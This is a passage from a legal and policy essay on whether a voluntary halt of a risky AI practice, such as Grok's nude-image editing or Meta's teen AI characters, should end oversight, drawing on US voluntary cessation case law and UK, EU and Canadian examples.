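# Should a developer's voluntary halt of a risky practice end oversight of it?

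## What counts as a voluntary halt, and what oversight can consist of

On 14 January 2026 the social media platform X announced that its AI chatbot, Grok, would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The next day Ofcom (2026), the regulator that enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, welcomed the change but continued the investigation of X it had begun on 12 January, because it still wanted to know what had gone wrong.

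When a company stops a risky AI practice while a court, regulator or legislature is looking into it, that body must decide whether to continue. If it drops the matter, the company may start again and people harmed by the practice may never get an answer, while continuing takes time and money even though the practice may already be over. US courts have a settled test, the voluntary cessation rule, for defendants who stop a practice during a lawsuit. But lawsuits are only one part of oversight, and "halt" covers several different things.

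### Stopping, promising to stop, and holding back

In the simplest case, a company stops something it was doing. X did this with its January restriction, which applied to all users, including paying ones, according to a company statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW. The same month, Meta closed its AI characters (chatbots with different personalities) to teenagers but not to adults. Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta halts teen access to AI characters*, quoted the company as "temporarily pausing" access while it built versions it considered suitable for teenagers. A halt can therefore be real but narrow, and the company may plan from the start to lift it.

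An announcement is also weaker evidence than a working restriction, and anyone judging whether a halt will last first needs to know whether it has happened. In March 2026 Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, took X and Grok's developer, xAI, to court in Amsterdam. The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (2026) reported that the group had used Grok to make a video of an undressed person shortly before the hearing. The court found reasonable doubt about whether the companies' safeguards worked.

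A promise to stop if some condition is met is a voluntary commitment rather than a halt. Voluntary commitments are public promises about future conduct that no law requires the company to make. For example, a developer might publish a policy of pausing training if tests show that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer doesn't stop anything when it publishes the policy. The promise's value depends on who decides whether the condition has been met, and on whether the company can rewrite the policy before then.

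A developer may also halt by withholding a model or product that is ready, or nearly ready, for release. Because the public has not used it, there is usually no harm from its use to investigate (though the way the company trained it may already be in dispute), and the company can argue that it has no practice to stop. OpenAI made a similar argument in a trademark case. A company called IYO had sued over OpenAI's plan to use the name "io" for AI hardware, and OpenAI replied that the voluntary cessation rule should not apply because it had never sold or advertised goods under the name. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Judge Trina Thompson applied the rule anyway. OpenAI had publicly announced the name before dropping it, so the ruling does not cover a product that nobody outside the company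 has heard of, and the case concerned a brand rather than safety. But it shows that a court may treat a plan as conduct that can resume.

### How voluntary is voluntary?

A voluntary halt is a developer's own decision to stop a practice without a binding order, meaning a command by a court or regulator whose breach carries a penalty. This definition covers halts whatever their motive or timing. At one extreme, a company withdraws a feature after an engineer notices a danger and before anyone outside has complained. Courts and regulators seldom have records of such halts because they had not opened a case.

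X announced its restriction nine days after Ofcom first contacted it about the images. Meta disclosed its pause days before a trial was due to start in New Mexico. OpenAI suspended an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account on 8 April 2026, and his former girlfriend sued the company the next day, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

The "io" dispute is at the late end of the range, and arguably past it. OpenAI decided to give up the name in February 2026, eight months after IYO sued. By then, a temporary restraining order (a judge's short-term ban, pending a fuller hearing) already blocked its use. At the April hearing on a longer ban, the defendants told the judge for the first time that eight trademark applications for similar names, filed by an entity called Weynorth Limited, had been dropped four days before. The judge declined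 to consider this because it came too late. She also questioned why a company that had renounced the name wanted to postpone the hearing until January 2027, about a month before it might launch its hardware. She called this "a red flag", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's 'io' Move Is 'Red Flag' in Trademark Suit, Judge Says* (2026).

Late timing is a reason to look harder, but it doesn't prove bad faith, since a company may first learn of a problem from a complaint. In the stalking case, OpenAI said it suspended the account when it was first informed of the situation. The plaintiff disputes this. In her court filing, quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), she alleges that OpenAI's safety systems had earlier flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and banned it. She also alleges that the company upheld the ban on appeal, then reversed itself the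 next day and apologised to him. If that is right, the April suspension was the second halt of the same practice.

A stop that a statute requires does not count as a voluntary halt. Minnesota has a law against AI "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in pictures. xAI asked a federal judge to suspend the law while the company challenged it, and the judge refused on 4 September 2026. Ticong (2026) reported in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* that Grok had already changed in the state by then. A company that obeys a law while fighting it in court has not itself decided to give up the practice, and its behaviour is little evidence of what it would do if the law no longer applied.

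### The four tasks of oversight

Oversight is the work a court, regulator or legislature does on a practice. It consists of four tasks, and a halt affects each differently.

**Orders about future conduct.** A court or regulator can forbid a company to continue a practice or resume it. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Amsterdam court's ruling of 26 March 2026 barred X from offering Grok on its platform for as long as people could exploit Grok to make illicit content, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €10 million. A halt affects this kind of oversight most directly, because there may be nothing left to forbid. But an order can still prohibit a company from reversing its halt. In the stalking case, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until 6 May, although OpenAI had locked it five days before. After the order, OpenAI could not restore access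 before that date without defying the court.

**Findings and penalties for past conduct.** A regulator can still find a company in breach, and penalise it, for what it did before a halt. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom gathers evidence, issues a provisional decision, hears the company's reply and then decides. If it finds a breach, it can require the company to remedy the harm and can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's most drastic power is to ask a court to make payment providers and advertisers withdraw from a platform, or to make internet providers block it, but it can do so only in the most serious cases of *ongoing* non-compliance. A genuine halt would therefore rule out these court orders but not a fine. Other authorities also opened investigations after X's change. Ofcom noted that the European Commission did so on 26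 January 2026 and that the UK's Information Commissioner followed.

**Monitoring.** Oversight can include monitoring what the company does, with or without a finding that it broke the law. In October 2026 Ofcom (2026) announced that X had submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles users' complaints about suspected hate and terror content, a matter separate from the Grok images. The report showed faster review, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X takes down illegal material, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*. Monitoring can also replace a formal case. Ofcom's *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* describes how the regulator judged that a risk assessment by Snap, the company behind Snapchat, understated the risks on its service. Ofcom had grounds for enforcement, but gave Snap a final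 opportunity to address its concerns instead of opening an investigation. If anything, monitoring is more useful after a halt, because without monitoring a regulator may first learn from the next victim that the practice has resumed.

**General rules for everyone.** One company's halt does not bind its competitors. On the day of the Amsterdam ruling, more than two months after X's restriction, the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for an EU-wide ban on AI services that undress people without their consent. The vote was only one step in making the law, but it shows that members did not treat X's change as a reason to drop the subject.

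These tasks also fall to different bodies. A court normally deals with the parties in front of it. A legislature can write a rule for a whole industry but does not usually fine a single firm. Someone who says "oversight" should end after a halt may therefore mean anything from dropping one request for a court order to abandoning a bill.

### Injunctions, moot cases, burdens and undertakings

An **injunction** is a court order to do something or, more often, to stop doing something. US Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms* describes it as an order against "one or more named parties", so an injunction against one developer does not bind its rivals. A judge may grant a preliminary injunction while the court is still finding out the facts, and decide later whether a permanent one is justified.

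In US law, a case is **moot** when no live dispute remains. (In British usage, a moot point is one still open to argument.) The Constitution gives federal courts power only over actual cases and controversies, so they must dismiss a moot case, as the US Supreme Court restated in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Under the voluntary cessation rule, however, a defendant who stops the challenged conduct makes the case moot only by showing that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to recur. The constitutional limit on federal courts does not apply to US state courts or foreign regulators. Ofcom's statute, for example, allows it to keep a file open after a company has corrected its conduct.

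The **burden of proof** is the duty to establish a disputed point, and the party that bears it loses if the evidence falls short. In a civil case the plaintiff generally bears it, and must usually show that a claim is more likely true than not. Who bears it matters a great deal after a halt, because deciding whether a company will resume a practice means predicting its choices, and the company holds most of the evidence. In the "io" case, OpenAI and its fellow defendants bore the burden. They pointed to their public statements that they had given up the name, but Judge Thompson held that they had not met their burden because they had been "essentially non-responsive" to IYO's requests for documents about the Weynorth applications.

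An **undertaking** is a formal promise to a court or regulator that can be enforced if the company breaks it. In *Hussain v Hussain*, a 1986 decision of the English Court of Appeal, Sir John Donaldson described an undertaking to the court as no less binding than an order in the same terms. In another English case, *Dr Erica Smith v Dr Christopher Backhouse*, the order the defendant signed warned that breaching his undertaking might put him in contempt of court, with penalties ranging from a fine to imprisonment.

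An undertaking to a court binds a developer in a way that a voluntary commitment does not, even where the two have the same wording. X gave an undertaking in August 2024, after Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which enforces privacy law, made an urgent application to the Irish High Court. The Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024) announced that X had agreed to suspend its use of personal data from European users' public posts to train Grok. The Irish Times' *X stopped using EU user data to train its AI tool* (2024) reported that the company made the promise to the court itself. The halt was only just voluntary, since X agreed to stop before any order required it, and once X had given the undertaking it could no longer change its mind at will.

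### Three positions

One view is that oversight should end once the practice stops, because oversight was meant to stop it and the authorities have other work to do. Ofcom partly acted on this view when it set aside one strand of its case on X, about protecting children from pornography, after X fixed the fault Ofcom had found (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*, 2026).

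A second view is that oversight should continue until there is a binding order, because a company that stopped voluntarily can start again. Judge Thompson's injunction over the "io" name is an example.

The third is that oversight may end without a ruling, but only on terms that someone can enforce. The Irish case ended that way in September 2024. The Data Protection Commission (2024) reported that the High Court struck out the proceedings because X had agreed to keep to its undertaking permanently.

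People who hold these views disagree first about facts, especially how easily a company can reverse a halt. An order adds little if reversal is slow, expensive and public, but it may be the only obstacle if an engineer can reverse the halt in an afternoon. They also disagree about whether the company should have to prove that the practice will not return, or its challenger that it will. Past harm is another point of disagreement. An enforceable promise may address it no better than a bare halt, since a company can bind itself for the future without anyone deciding whether it broke the law before. Finally, they disagree about how far good conduct by one company, or by several that have made similar promises, can replace a rule that binds the whole industry.

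## How courts treat a defendant who has already stopped

Since at least 1897, US federal courts have dealt with defendants who stop the disputed conduct during a lawsuit. Judges now decide first whether the case is moot and then whether to issue an injunction. Under the voluntary cessation rule, the defendant must prove that the case is moot. If the defendant fails, the case continues, and the plaintiff must show a real danger of repetition to get an injunction. Because the burden of proof shifts to the plaintiff, a defendant can lose on mootness and still avoid an injunction.

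### A live case without an injunction

One example is an antitrust case about company boards. The Clayton Act forbids one person to be a director of two large competing companies. Hancock, a partner in the investment bank Lehman Brothers, sat on the boards of three pairs of companies that the US government considered competitors, including the retailers Sears Roebuck and Bond Stores. By the government's account, officials spent five years trying to persuade him that this was illegal before they sued. Soon after the suit, he resigned from one board in each pair. The defendants told the court under oath that the overlaps had ended and that they did not intend to revive them. The trial judge saw not "the slightest threat" of a future violation and dismissed the case.

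In *United States v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the case was not moot even though the defendant had stopped the challenged practice. He could resume it, and the public had an interest in settling whether it was legal. If stopping were enough to make a case moot, any defendant who stopped would be entitled to a dismissal, which the Court called "a powerful weapon against public law enforcement". A defendant could still prove that a case was moot, but the burden was heavy, and a statement of good intentions did not meet it.

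The government lost anyway, because it had not shown that it needed an injunction. For that it had to establish "some cognizable danger of recurrent violation", which is more than the mere possibility that keeps a case alive. The Court told trial judges to look at all the circumstances, including:

- whether the defendant sincerely intends to comply;
- how effectively it has stopped (the point on which the Amsterdam court, applying Dutch law, doubted Grok's safeguards);
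- in some cases, the character of the past violations.

The sworn statements that had failed to make the case moot now counted in Hancock's favour. The government cited the three overlaps, the five years of warnings, his refusal to concede that he had broken the law and his failure to promise not to take similar posts. The justices said this might have persuaded them if they had been the trial court. But they could reverse the trial judge only if the decision had no reasonable basis, and they found that it had one. The government had only recently begun to enforce the rule systematically, and the two sides might have spent those five years working out whether the directorships were legal. The government had also filed no evidence to contradict the sworn statements. The result therefore depended a good deal on deference to the trial judge, and another judge could have granted an injunction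 on the same facts.

Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting with Justice Hugo Black, thought the court should have asked whether Lehman Brothers was likely to seek board seats again, regardless of what one partner had given up. Hancock had testified in 1940 that the bank's "traditional practice" was to ask for a seat when it arranged a company's financing. The same difficulty arises when an AI developer withdraws one feature but continues to build similar ones. If a court defines the conduct narrowly, the company can more easily show that it will not resume that conduct.

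The Court later stated the mootness test more strictly. In *United States v. Concentrated Phosphate Export Association* (as published by vLex), a 1968 antitrust case, a new regulation had reduced the practical importance of the dispute. The case continued because the sellers would still have been free to act together in some situations where the government said they had to compete. The Court called the test "stringent" and said a case might become moot if later events made it "absolutely clear" that nobody could reasonably expect the conduct to recur.

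### Why the burden moves to the defendant

The fullest explanation of that burden comes from a pollution case. Laidlaw, a waste company, had a permit that limited how much mercury its incinerator plant in Roebuck, South Carolina, could discharge into the North Tyger River. It exceeded the limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. In April 1992 the environmental group Friends of the Earth and a local ally announced that they would sue.

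The Clean Water Act lets citizens sue polluters unless a state is already "diligently prosecuting" the same violations. Laidlaw's lawyer therefore asked the state regulator to sue the company, drafted the regulator's complaint and paid the filing fee. The regulator and Laidlaw settled for $100,000 on the last day before the groups could sue. A federal judge decided that this was not diligent prosecution and let the groups' suit proceed.

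When ruling in 1997, the judge considered Laidlaw to have been in "substantial compliance" since August 1992, although it had exceeded the mercury limit 13 times after the groups sued. The judge refused an injunction but imposed a civil penalty of $405,800, payable to the US Treasury. An appeals court then threw out the case as moot, because Laidlaw now complied with its permit and the groups had not appealed the refusal of an injunction.

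The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Friends of the Earth, Inc. v. Laidlaw Environmental Services (TOC), Inc.* (2000). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that the appeals court had confused mootness with standing, the requirement that a plaintiff have a concrete stake when the lawsuit begins. A plaintiff who sues to force a company to comply with the law must show at the outset that the unlawful conduct will probably occur or continue, and that the harm is imminent. Once the suit is properly under way, a defendant that stops must show that the conduct will not return. A case can therefore continue over a risk that would have been too speculative to start it.

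Ginsburg illustrated this with *Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a challenge to police chokeholds. The plaintiff had no standing to seek an injunction because he could not show a realistic threat that officers would choke him again. Los Angeles had also declared a moratorium on chokeholds, but this would not have made an otherwise valid claim moot because it was not permanent.

Part of the reason for treating the two stages differently is cost. Standing keeps courts from spending time on disputes in which nobody has a real stake. When a defendant argues that a case has become moot, however, the court may already have worked on it for years, and abandoning it may waste more than it saves. (Ginsburg added that this does not allow a court to continue when a party plainly has no interest left, for example because the two sides have settled.)

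The date of a halt therefore matters a great deal, because a plaintiff who sues after the conduct has ended cannot rely on a presumption that it will resume. In an earlier case, which Ginsburg quoted, the Court had said that using the presumption this way "makes a sword out of a shield". OpenAI suspended the alleged stalker's ChatGPT account one day before his former girlfriend sued. In federal court, a plaintiff in her position would have to show from the start that the company was likely to restore his access. If OpenAI had suspended the account a day after she sued, the company would have had to show that it would not restore his access.

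Laidlaw also argued that a fine paid to the Treasury does nothing for people who live beside the river. The Court answered that a fine can protect them by deterring further violations, because a defendant "once hit in its pocketbook will surely think twice before polluting again". Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that it is the availability of penalties that deters, whether or not a court imposes one in a particular case. The majority replied that the threat of a penalty deters only if it is credible.

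There may still have been a risk to deter even though the court refused an injunction. An injunction could have required a federal court to supervise the plant for years, and a judge may reasonably prefer a fine. It is less clear whether this fine was large enough. The trial judge found that Laidlaw had gained $1,092,581 by breaking the mercury limit, more than twice the penalty, but expected legal costs to add to the deterrent.

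While the case was on its way to the Supreme Court, Laidlaw reported that it had permanently closed and dismantled the plant and put it up for sale. But the environmental groups pointed out that Laidlaw still held its discharge permit, and the justices sent the dispute over future violations back to the lower courts.

### Which promises are enough

A company can meet the burden without closing a plant if its promise is broad and binding enough. Nike sued a smaller shoe company called Already, alleging that two of its designs infringed the trademark on Nike's Air Force 1. Already counterclaimed that the trademark was invalid. Eight months after suing, Nike stopped enforcing the trademark against Already. It issued a "Covenant Not to Sue" and asked the court to dismiss both its own claims and Already's counterclaim.

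In *Already v. Nike* (2013, reproduced by FindLaw), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Nike's promise not to sue made Already's counterclaim moot. The lower courts had wrongly put the burden of proof on Already rather than Nike, but the justices found that Nike met it. The promise was unconditional and irrevocable, ruled out demands as well as lawsuits, and protected Already's distributors and customers. It covered past and current designs and any "colorable imitations" of them, including ones Already had not yet made. Nike had told the courts that it could not foresee an infringing shoe outside the promise, so it would have had difficulty arguing otherwise later.

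Once Nike had shown all this, Already had to point to concrete plans for a shoe that the covenant might not cover, because only Already knew its plans. It never did, even when the justices asked its lawyer directly. Already also argued that investors would stay away as long as the trademark existed, and that large companies could use such covenants to bully small rivals and then escape a ruling. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that these fears are not a concrete injury once the threatened conduct clearly will not recur.

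Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices who joined the decision, warned that a covenant should not become an automatic way out for a company that has sued and no longer wants to risk losing. The lawsuit alone can scare off retailers and investors. He also thought it would be unfair to make the smaller company reveal its business plans just to keep the case going. Kennedy wanted courts to require the company seeking dismissal to make a substantial showing first.

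The government offered much less in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, alleged that FBI agents in Sudan told him he was on the No Fly List, which bars people from flights to, from or within the United States. He alleged that the agents said they would help get him off the list if he informed on members of his mosque in Portland, Oregon. Fikre refused and later sued, claiming among other things that the government had listed him because of his religion. In May 2016, during the case, the government took him off the list without explanation and asked the court to dismiss his suit.

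After an appeals court found that removing Fikre from the list was not enough to end the case, the government submitted a declaration from an official at the Terrorist Screening Center that he would not be put back on it "based on the currently available information". The justices unanimously held that this was not enough either. The declaration might mean that nothing Fikre had already done would put him back on the list, but it gave no assurance about what would happen if he did similar things again, such as attending a particular mosque or refusing another request to become an informant.

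The government also pointed to the years that had passed since 2016 without a new listing. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, answered that a case does not become moot just because a defendant stops and then keeps litigating for some time, since the defendant might resume at "some more propitious moment". Under a looser rule, a defendant could stop, win a dismissal, start again and repeat the cycle, a tactic known as strategic mooting.

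The Court did not, however, require the government to admit that listing Fikre had been wrong. Repudiating past conduct may help to show that it will not recur, but a defendant can prove that it has stopped for good while still insisting that it acted lawfully. Nike did this with its covenant, in which it conceded nothing about the trademark and explained only that further litigation was not worth the time and expense.

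Gorsuch called the ruling provisional, since the government might still show that the case was moot as more facts emerged. He also wrote that the standard is the same for public and private defendants, although some lower courts have been readier to trust officials. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, wrote separately that the government need not always disclose classified information to show that a case is moot, and that unclassified evidence might sometimes be enough.

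Many announcements by AI companies would fail these standards. Meta said it was "temporarily pausing" teenagers' access to its AI characters, which gives a court reason to expect the characters to return in some form. A statement that a feature is unavailable under current policy has much the same weakness as the No Fly List declaration, because the company can change the policy. To match Nike, a developer would have to promise, unconditionally and irrevocably, to give up the practice and close variants of it.

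### When stopping did end the case

An August 2026 ruling reached the opposite result, although the defendant had promised nothing comparable. On 27 January 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sent federal agencies a memo telling them to pause grants and loans. Many recipients understood this as a freeze on nearly all federal funding. On 28 January OMB issued guidance saying that the pause covered only programmes affected by certain presidential orders. At about the same time, a group of organisations that depended on federal money sued. OMB withdrew the memo on 29 January.

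The trial judge refused to treat the case as moot. The White House press secretary had posted that the withdrawal was "NOT a rescission of the federal funding freeze", and there was evidence that some recipients still could not get their money. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, which the government appealed.

The D.C. Circuit set the injunction aside on appeal. In *National Council of Nonprofits v. OMB* (2026), published by LAW.co, Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan wrote that the challenge was "likely moot". The order of events mattered most. Before OMB knew that anyone had sued, it had said that it did not want an across-the-board freeze, so it could hardly have said this to escape the lawsuit. The government also never tried to defend such a freeze in court. The judges read the press secretary's post as a message to the public about the presidential orders, which remained in force. They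 thought the continuing freezes could have come from those orders or from delays in restarting payments.

The decision is limited because the court was reviewing a preliminary injunction and needed to find only that the case was *probably* moot. The court also suggested that the voluntary cessation rule might not apply when nothing indicates that a defendant is manipulating the court. That is hard to reconcile with *Fikre*, in which the Supreme Court put the burden on the defendant "in all cases". But the D.C. Circuit did not rely on this suggestion, because it concluded that the government had probably met the burden anyway. In a separate order the same day, *National Council of Nonprofits v. Office of Management and Budget* (2026), the D.C. Circuit delayed the ruling's effect until seven days after it had dealt with any timely request for a rehearing.

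Another appeals court, the First Circuit, had upheld an injunction against the same memo earlier in 2026, after OMB had withdrawn it. Srinivasan explained that the plaintiffs in Washington had challenged only the memo, while those in the First Circuit case had also challenged freezes by individual agencies, some of which began before the memo. The trial judge in the First Circuit case had also found that the memo's effects continued after its withdrawal. Someone who sues an AI developer over a single policy document runs the same risk, since the company can replace the document and continue the practice in another form.

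The Supreme Court had been similarly forgiving to a private company in 1972, when it treated *SEC v. Medical Committee for Human Rights* as moot. Dow Chemical had resisted putting a shareholder proposal to a vote, then gave way, and the proposal did badly. According to the dissent, which FindLaw reproduces, the majority thought it "purely a matter of conjecture" that the shareholders would try again and that Dow would again refuse. The dissent objected that Dow's change of course was just the kind of voluntary halt that should not end a case. The majority's approach also fits poorly with *Fikre*, where the justices refused to accept guesses about the plaintiff's behaviour in place of an assurance from the defendant.

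### Why claims for money survive

A halt can remove the need for an injunction against future conduct, but a court can still order the defendant to pay damages for harm already done. In *Lyons*, the chokehold case, the plaintiff could not seek an injunction but could still pursue damages. Likewise, someone harmed by an AI feature can seek compensation after the developer withdraws it, provided the law gives that person a claim.

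Justice John Paul Stevens applied the same reasoning to civil penalties in a separate opinion in *Laidlaw*. The majority had left open whether closing the plant might make the case moot. Stevens thought the penalty would stand even if Laidlaw had gone out of business and could never pollute again. Under the Clean Water Act, a company becomes liable for a penalty when it violates its permit, and its later conduct cannot cancel that liability. He compared civil penalties to punitive damages, which nobody thinks a defendant can escape by behaving well after being sued.

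The organisations that sued OMB had asked only for orders and declarations about the future, so they had no claim for money to pursue if those requests failed. Private plaintiffs also cannot seek civil penalties for violations that ended before they sued, although the federal government can. If a company stops before anyone sues, any fine therefore depends on whether a public authority pursues it.

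### Canada lets judges decide a moot case

Canadian courts, unlike US federal courts, can decide a moot case. Joseph Borowski challenged the abortion provisions of Canada's Criminal Code, arguing that they violated the rights of the foetus. Before the Supreme Court heard his appeal, it struck down the provisions in another case, for different reasons.

Under the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Borowski v. Canada (Attorney General)* (1989), a judge first decides whether the concrete dispute has disappeared. If it has, the judge may still hear the case after considering whether both sides will argue it fully, whether it justifies the court's time, and whether a ruling would go beyond the court's proper role. The judge has discretion in weighing these considerations, and one strong consideration can outweigh the other two. Borowski's appeal was fully argued, but the Court declined to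 decide it because a ruling would have had no practical effect on the parties, and an abstract statement about foetal rights could have pre-empted a decision by Parliament.

In *MacKinnon v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026), the Federal Court of Appeal used this discretion to reach the opposite result. Two men had challenged Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's advice to prorogue Parliament (end its session). By the time they appealed, that Parliament no longer existed. The judges held that the appeal was moot but decided to hear it anyway. Prorogations last about 40 days on average, so a similar case would probably also become moot before an appeal court could reach it. Only one Canadian court appeared ever to have considered the legal questions. All the parties wanted the appeal to go ahead, but the judges said they could not simply "rubber stamp" that agreement.

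Neither Canadian case involved a company that had stopped the challenged practice, but the approach would give a judge a reason to rule on an AI practice that companies adopt and abandon faster than courts can hear appeals. US courts have a narrower exception, which treats a dispute as live if the conduct is "capable of repetition, yet evading review".

### What has and has not satisfied US courts

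The outcomes below concern only mootness. A defendant that failed to make a case moot could still avoid an injunction, as Hancock and Laidlaw did.

| Case | What the defendant did | Moot? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W. T. Grant* (1953) | Resigned from the boards and disclaimed any intention to return | No | A statement of intent left the defendant free to resume |
| *Concentrated Phosphate* (1968) | Relied on a new regulation that narrowed the dispute | No | Some of the disputed conduct remained possible |
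| *Medical Committee* (1972) | Allowed the shareholder vote it had resisted | Yes | The majority considered a repeat conjectural |
| *Laidlaw* (2000) | Complied with its permit, then closed the plant | Not on the facts so far | The company kept its permit, and lower courts had not examined the risk of new violations |
| *Already v. Nike* (2013) | Gave an unconditional, irrevocable promise that covered future designs | Yes | Already had no plans that fell outside the promise |
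| *Fikre* (2024) | Removed Fikre from the list, gave an assurance based on current information and did not relist him for years | Not on the facts so far | The assurance did not cover similar conduct by Fikre in future |
| *National Council of Nonprofits* (2026) | Disavowed a general freeze before it knew of the lawsuit, then withdrew the memo | Probably | The timing suggested that OMB was not trying to escape a ruling |

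## The case for ending oversight once the practice stops

US courts can often continue a case after the defendant stops the practice, but that doesn't mean they should. Oversight of a risky AI practice is meant to protect people from it. Once a developer has withdrawn a harmful feature, ordering its withdrawal may give people no further protection, and officials can open a new case if the feature comes back.

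This reasoning is stronger against orders about future conduct than against penalties for past conduct. It assumes that the practice really has stopped, which the Amsterdam court doubted in Grok's case. People who favour ending oversight also argue that officials have more urgent work, that courts make bad law when the parties have little at stake, and that companies won't stop early unless they gain something by it.

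### More urgent work

Investigators who work on a practice that a company has abandoned have less time for practices that are still hurting people. US pollution officials have long faced this choice. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) cited a 1999 review by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in which about half of the states said they lacked the resources for the inspections they had committed to. They also cited a finding by the Environmental Working Group, a non-profit, that hundreds of important facilities had gone two years without an inspection.

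The EPA has recently put more weight on quick correction. In a December 2025 memo, senior official Craig Pritzlaff told enforcement staff to take a "compliance first" approach. Sowecke and Self's *Compliance First for the New Year* (2026) described this as a shift from long investigations and expansive demands towards an efficient return to compliance. Crowell & Moring's *Aligning with EPA's Compliance-First Enforcement Policy* reported that some critics fear leniency and more harm to the public. K&L Gates' *Navigating EPA's New Enforcement Playbook* (2026) pointed out that the memo's exceptions cover most conventional EPA cases, so the practical change may be modest.

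A regulator that is short of time has a good reason to give a case lower priority, but a weaker reason to close it. Keeping an inactive case open takes few resources, although the uncertainty may hurt the company. A regulator can also drop part of a case, as Ofcom did with one strand of its X investigation.

How much work officials save by ending oversight depends on when the company stops. A halt in the first week may spare them a year of work, but dropping a case at a late stage can waste more than it saves, as the Supreme Court noted in *Laidlaw*. If officials drop a case late and other companies use the same practice, they may have to gather much of the same evidence again.

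### Rulings on abandoned practices

A company that has given up a practice may not spend much defending it. The judge may then hear a strong argument from only one side, and the resulting precedent can hurt other companies that would have put up a better defence. In an AI case, the judge may also be ruling on a system the developer has since replaced. *Far from a "Moot" Issue* (Janssen, 2021) lists similar reasons US courts have given for dismissing moot cases. The courts want properly motivated parties and want to prevent collusion, in which two friendly sides stage a dispute to obtain a ruling.

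The Supreme Court has applied this principle even when both sides had good lawyers. In *Kremens v. Bartley* (1977), Pennsylvania had repealed its procedures for committing juveniles to mental institutions after young people challenged them in court. The Court treated the challenge to the old procedures as moot and wrote that well-prepared lawyers could not take the place of a live dispute between the parties.

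But a defendant may stop because it expects to lose, even though it still cares about the outcome. New York City restricted where people with a licence to keep a gun at home could take it, and two courts upheld the rule. After the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, the city relaxed the rule, and the state passed a law that made the old version illegal. The Court held in 2020 that the challenge to the old rule was moot. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, writing that the Court should be wary of parties who "manufacture mootness in order to evade review". He also argued that the gun owners could still gain from a ruling, because the new rule required them to travel directly to their destination.

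The worry about poor argument was weak in the New York case because the city had already argued its side in full. It is stronger when a developer stops in the first weeks, before either side has gathered much evidence. Even then, it is mainly a reason for a court to avoid a broad legal ruling. A regulator can still establish what happened, and a company facing a large fine for past conduct has a strong reason to defend itself properly.

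### The benefit of the doubt for public officials

Some US appeals courts make it easier for public officials than for companies to end a case by stopping the challenged practice. The University of Illinois required students to get approval before they posted material about off-campus elections. Soon after the group Speech First sued, the university repealed the rule through a formal process in its senate. An associate dean swore that the university did not intend to bring it back.

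In *Speech First v. Killeen* (2020), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the challenge to the university's repealed rule was moot. It presumed that the university, as part of the state government, was acting in good faith. When the defendants are public officials, the judges wrote, "we place greater stock in their acts of self-correction", provided that these appear genuine. Judge Michael Brennan accepted the presumption but dissented, reasoning that the university had imposed the repeal procedure on itself and could quickly reverse the repeal, and that the associate dean could not bind the senate.

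The usual justification is that officials are "public servants, not self-interested private parties", a phrase that Janssen quoted from another appeals court. Some courts also assume that a formal change of policy is more than a tactic to end a lawsuit. In some courts the presumption only lightens the government's burden, but in others it shifts the burden to the challenger, who must show that the government is "virtually certain" to re-enact the rule.

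Critics reply that the Supreme Court has never adopted this presumption. In *City of Mesquite v. Aladdin's Castle* (1982), it refused to treat a case as moot after a city removed the disputed wording from an ordinance, because the city could put it back. In *Fikre*, it held the government to the same standard as a private defendant. Janssen added that a current official's good intentions may mean little when a successor can abandon them. The presumption also gives unpredictable results. According to the law review note *Manufacturing Sovereign State Mootness* (2021), the Sixth Circuit refused to treat a case against another university as moot, although its policy was almost identical to the one in *Killeen*.

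The main justification for the presumption doesn't cover AI developers, because they are self-interested private parties. The presumption may also be too generous to officials. Konisky and Teodoro (2015) studied how US authorities enforce the Clean Air Act, and their theory implies that public agencies are less likely than similar private firms to comply with regulations. One reason is that penalising another part of government hurts a regulator politically. If Konisky and Teodoro are right, courts have less reason to favour officials, though that wouldn't be a reason to trust companies more.

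A formal procedure is a better reason for trust, since it can make a change harder to reverse. The Sixth Circuit gives more weight to a change made through something like a legislative process than to one that officials can easily undo. Most product decisions at an AI company are also easy to undo. A developer could adopt a slower procedure for restoring a feature, but a court would then rely on the procedure and would not need to presume good faith.

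Private defendants can also point to how and why they stopped. The Eleventh Circuit asks whether the conduct was isolated or deliberate, whether the defendant had a genuine change of heart, and whether it has acknowledged liability. In *Sheely v. MRI Radiology Network* (2007), a medical company failed on all three. It had refused to admit animals for years, changed its policy on service animals nine months into a disability lawsuit, and still insisted it had acted lawfully. A developer would have a much better case if it withdrew a feature after one unexpected failure, before anyone complained, and admitted the fault.

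### Rewarding companies that stop early

Suppose a company faces the same investigation and fine whether it withdraws a feature now or after losing in court two years later. If it stops now, it gives up two years of revenue and may appear to admit fault. Its lawyers could reasonably advise it to continue, which would expose more people to harm.

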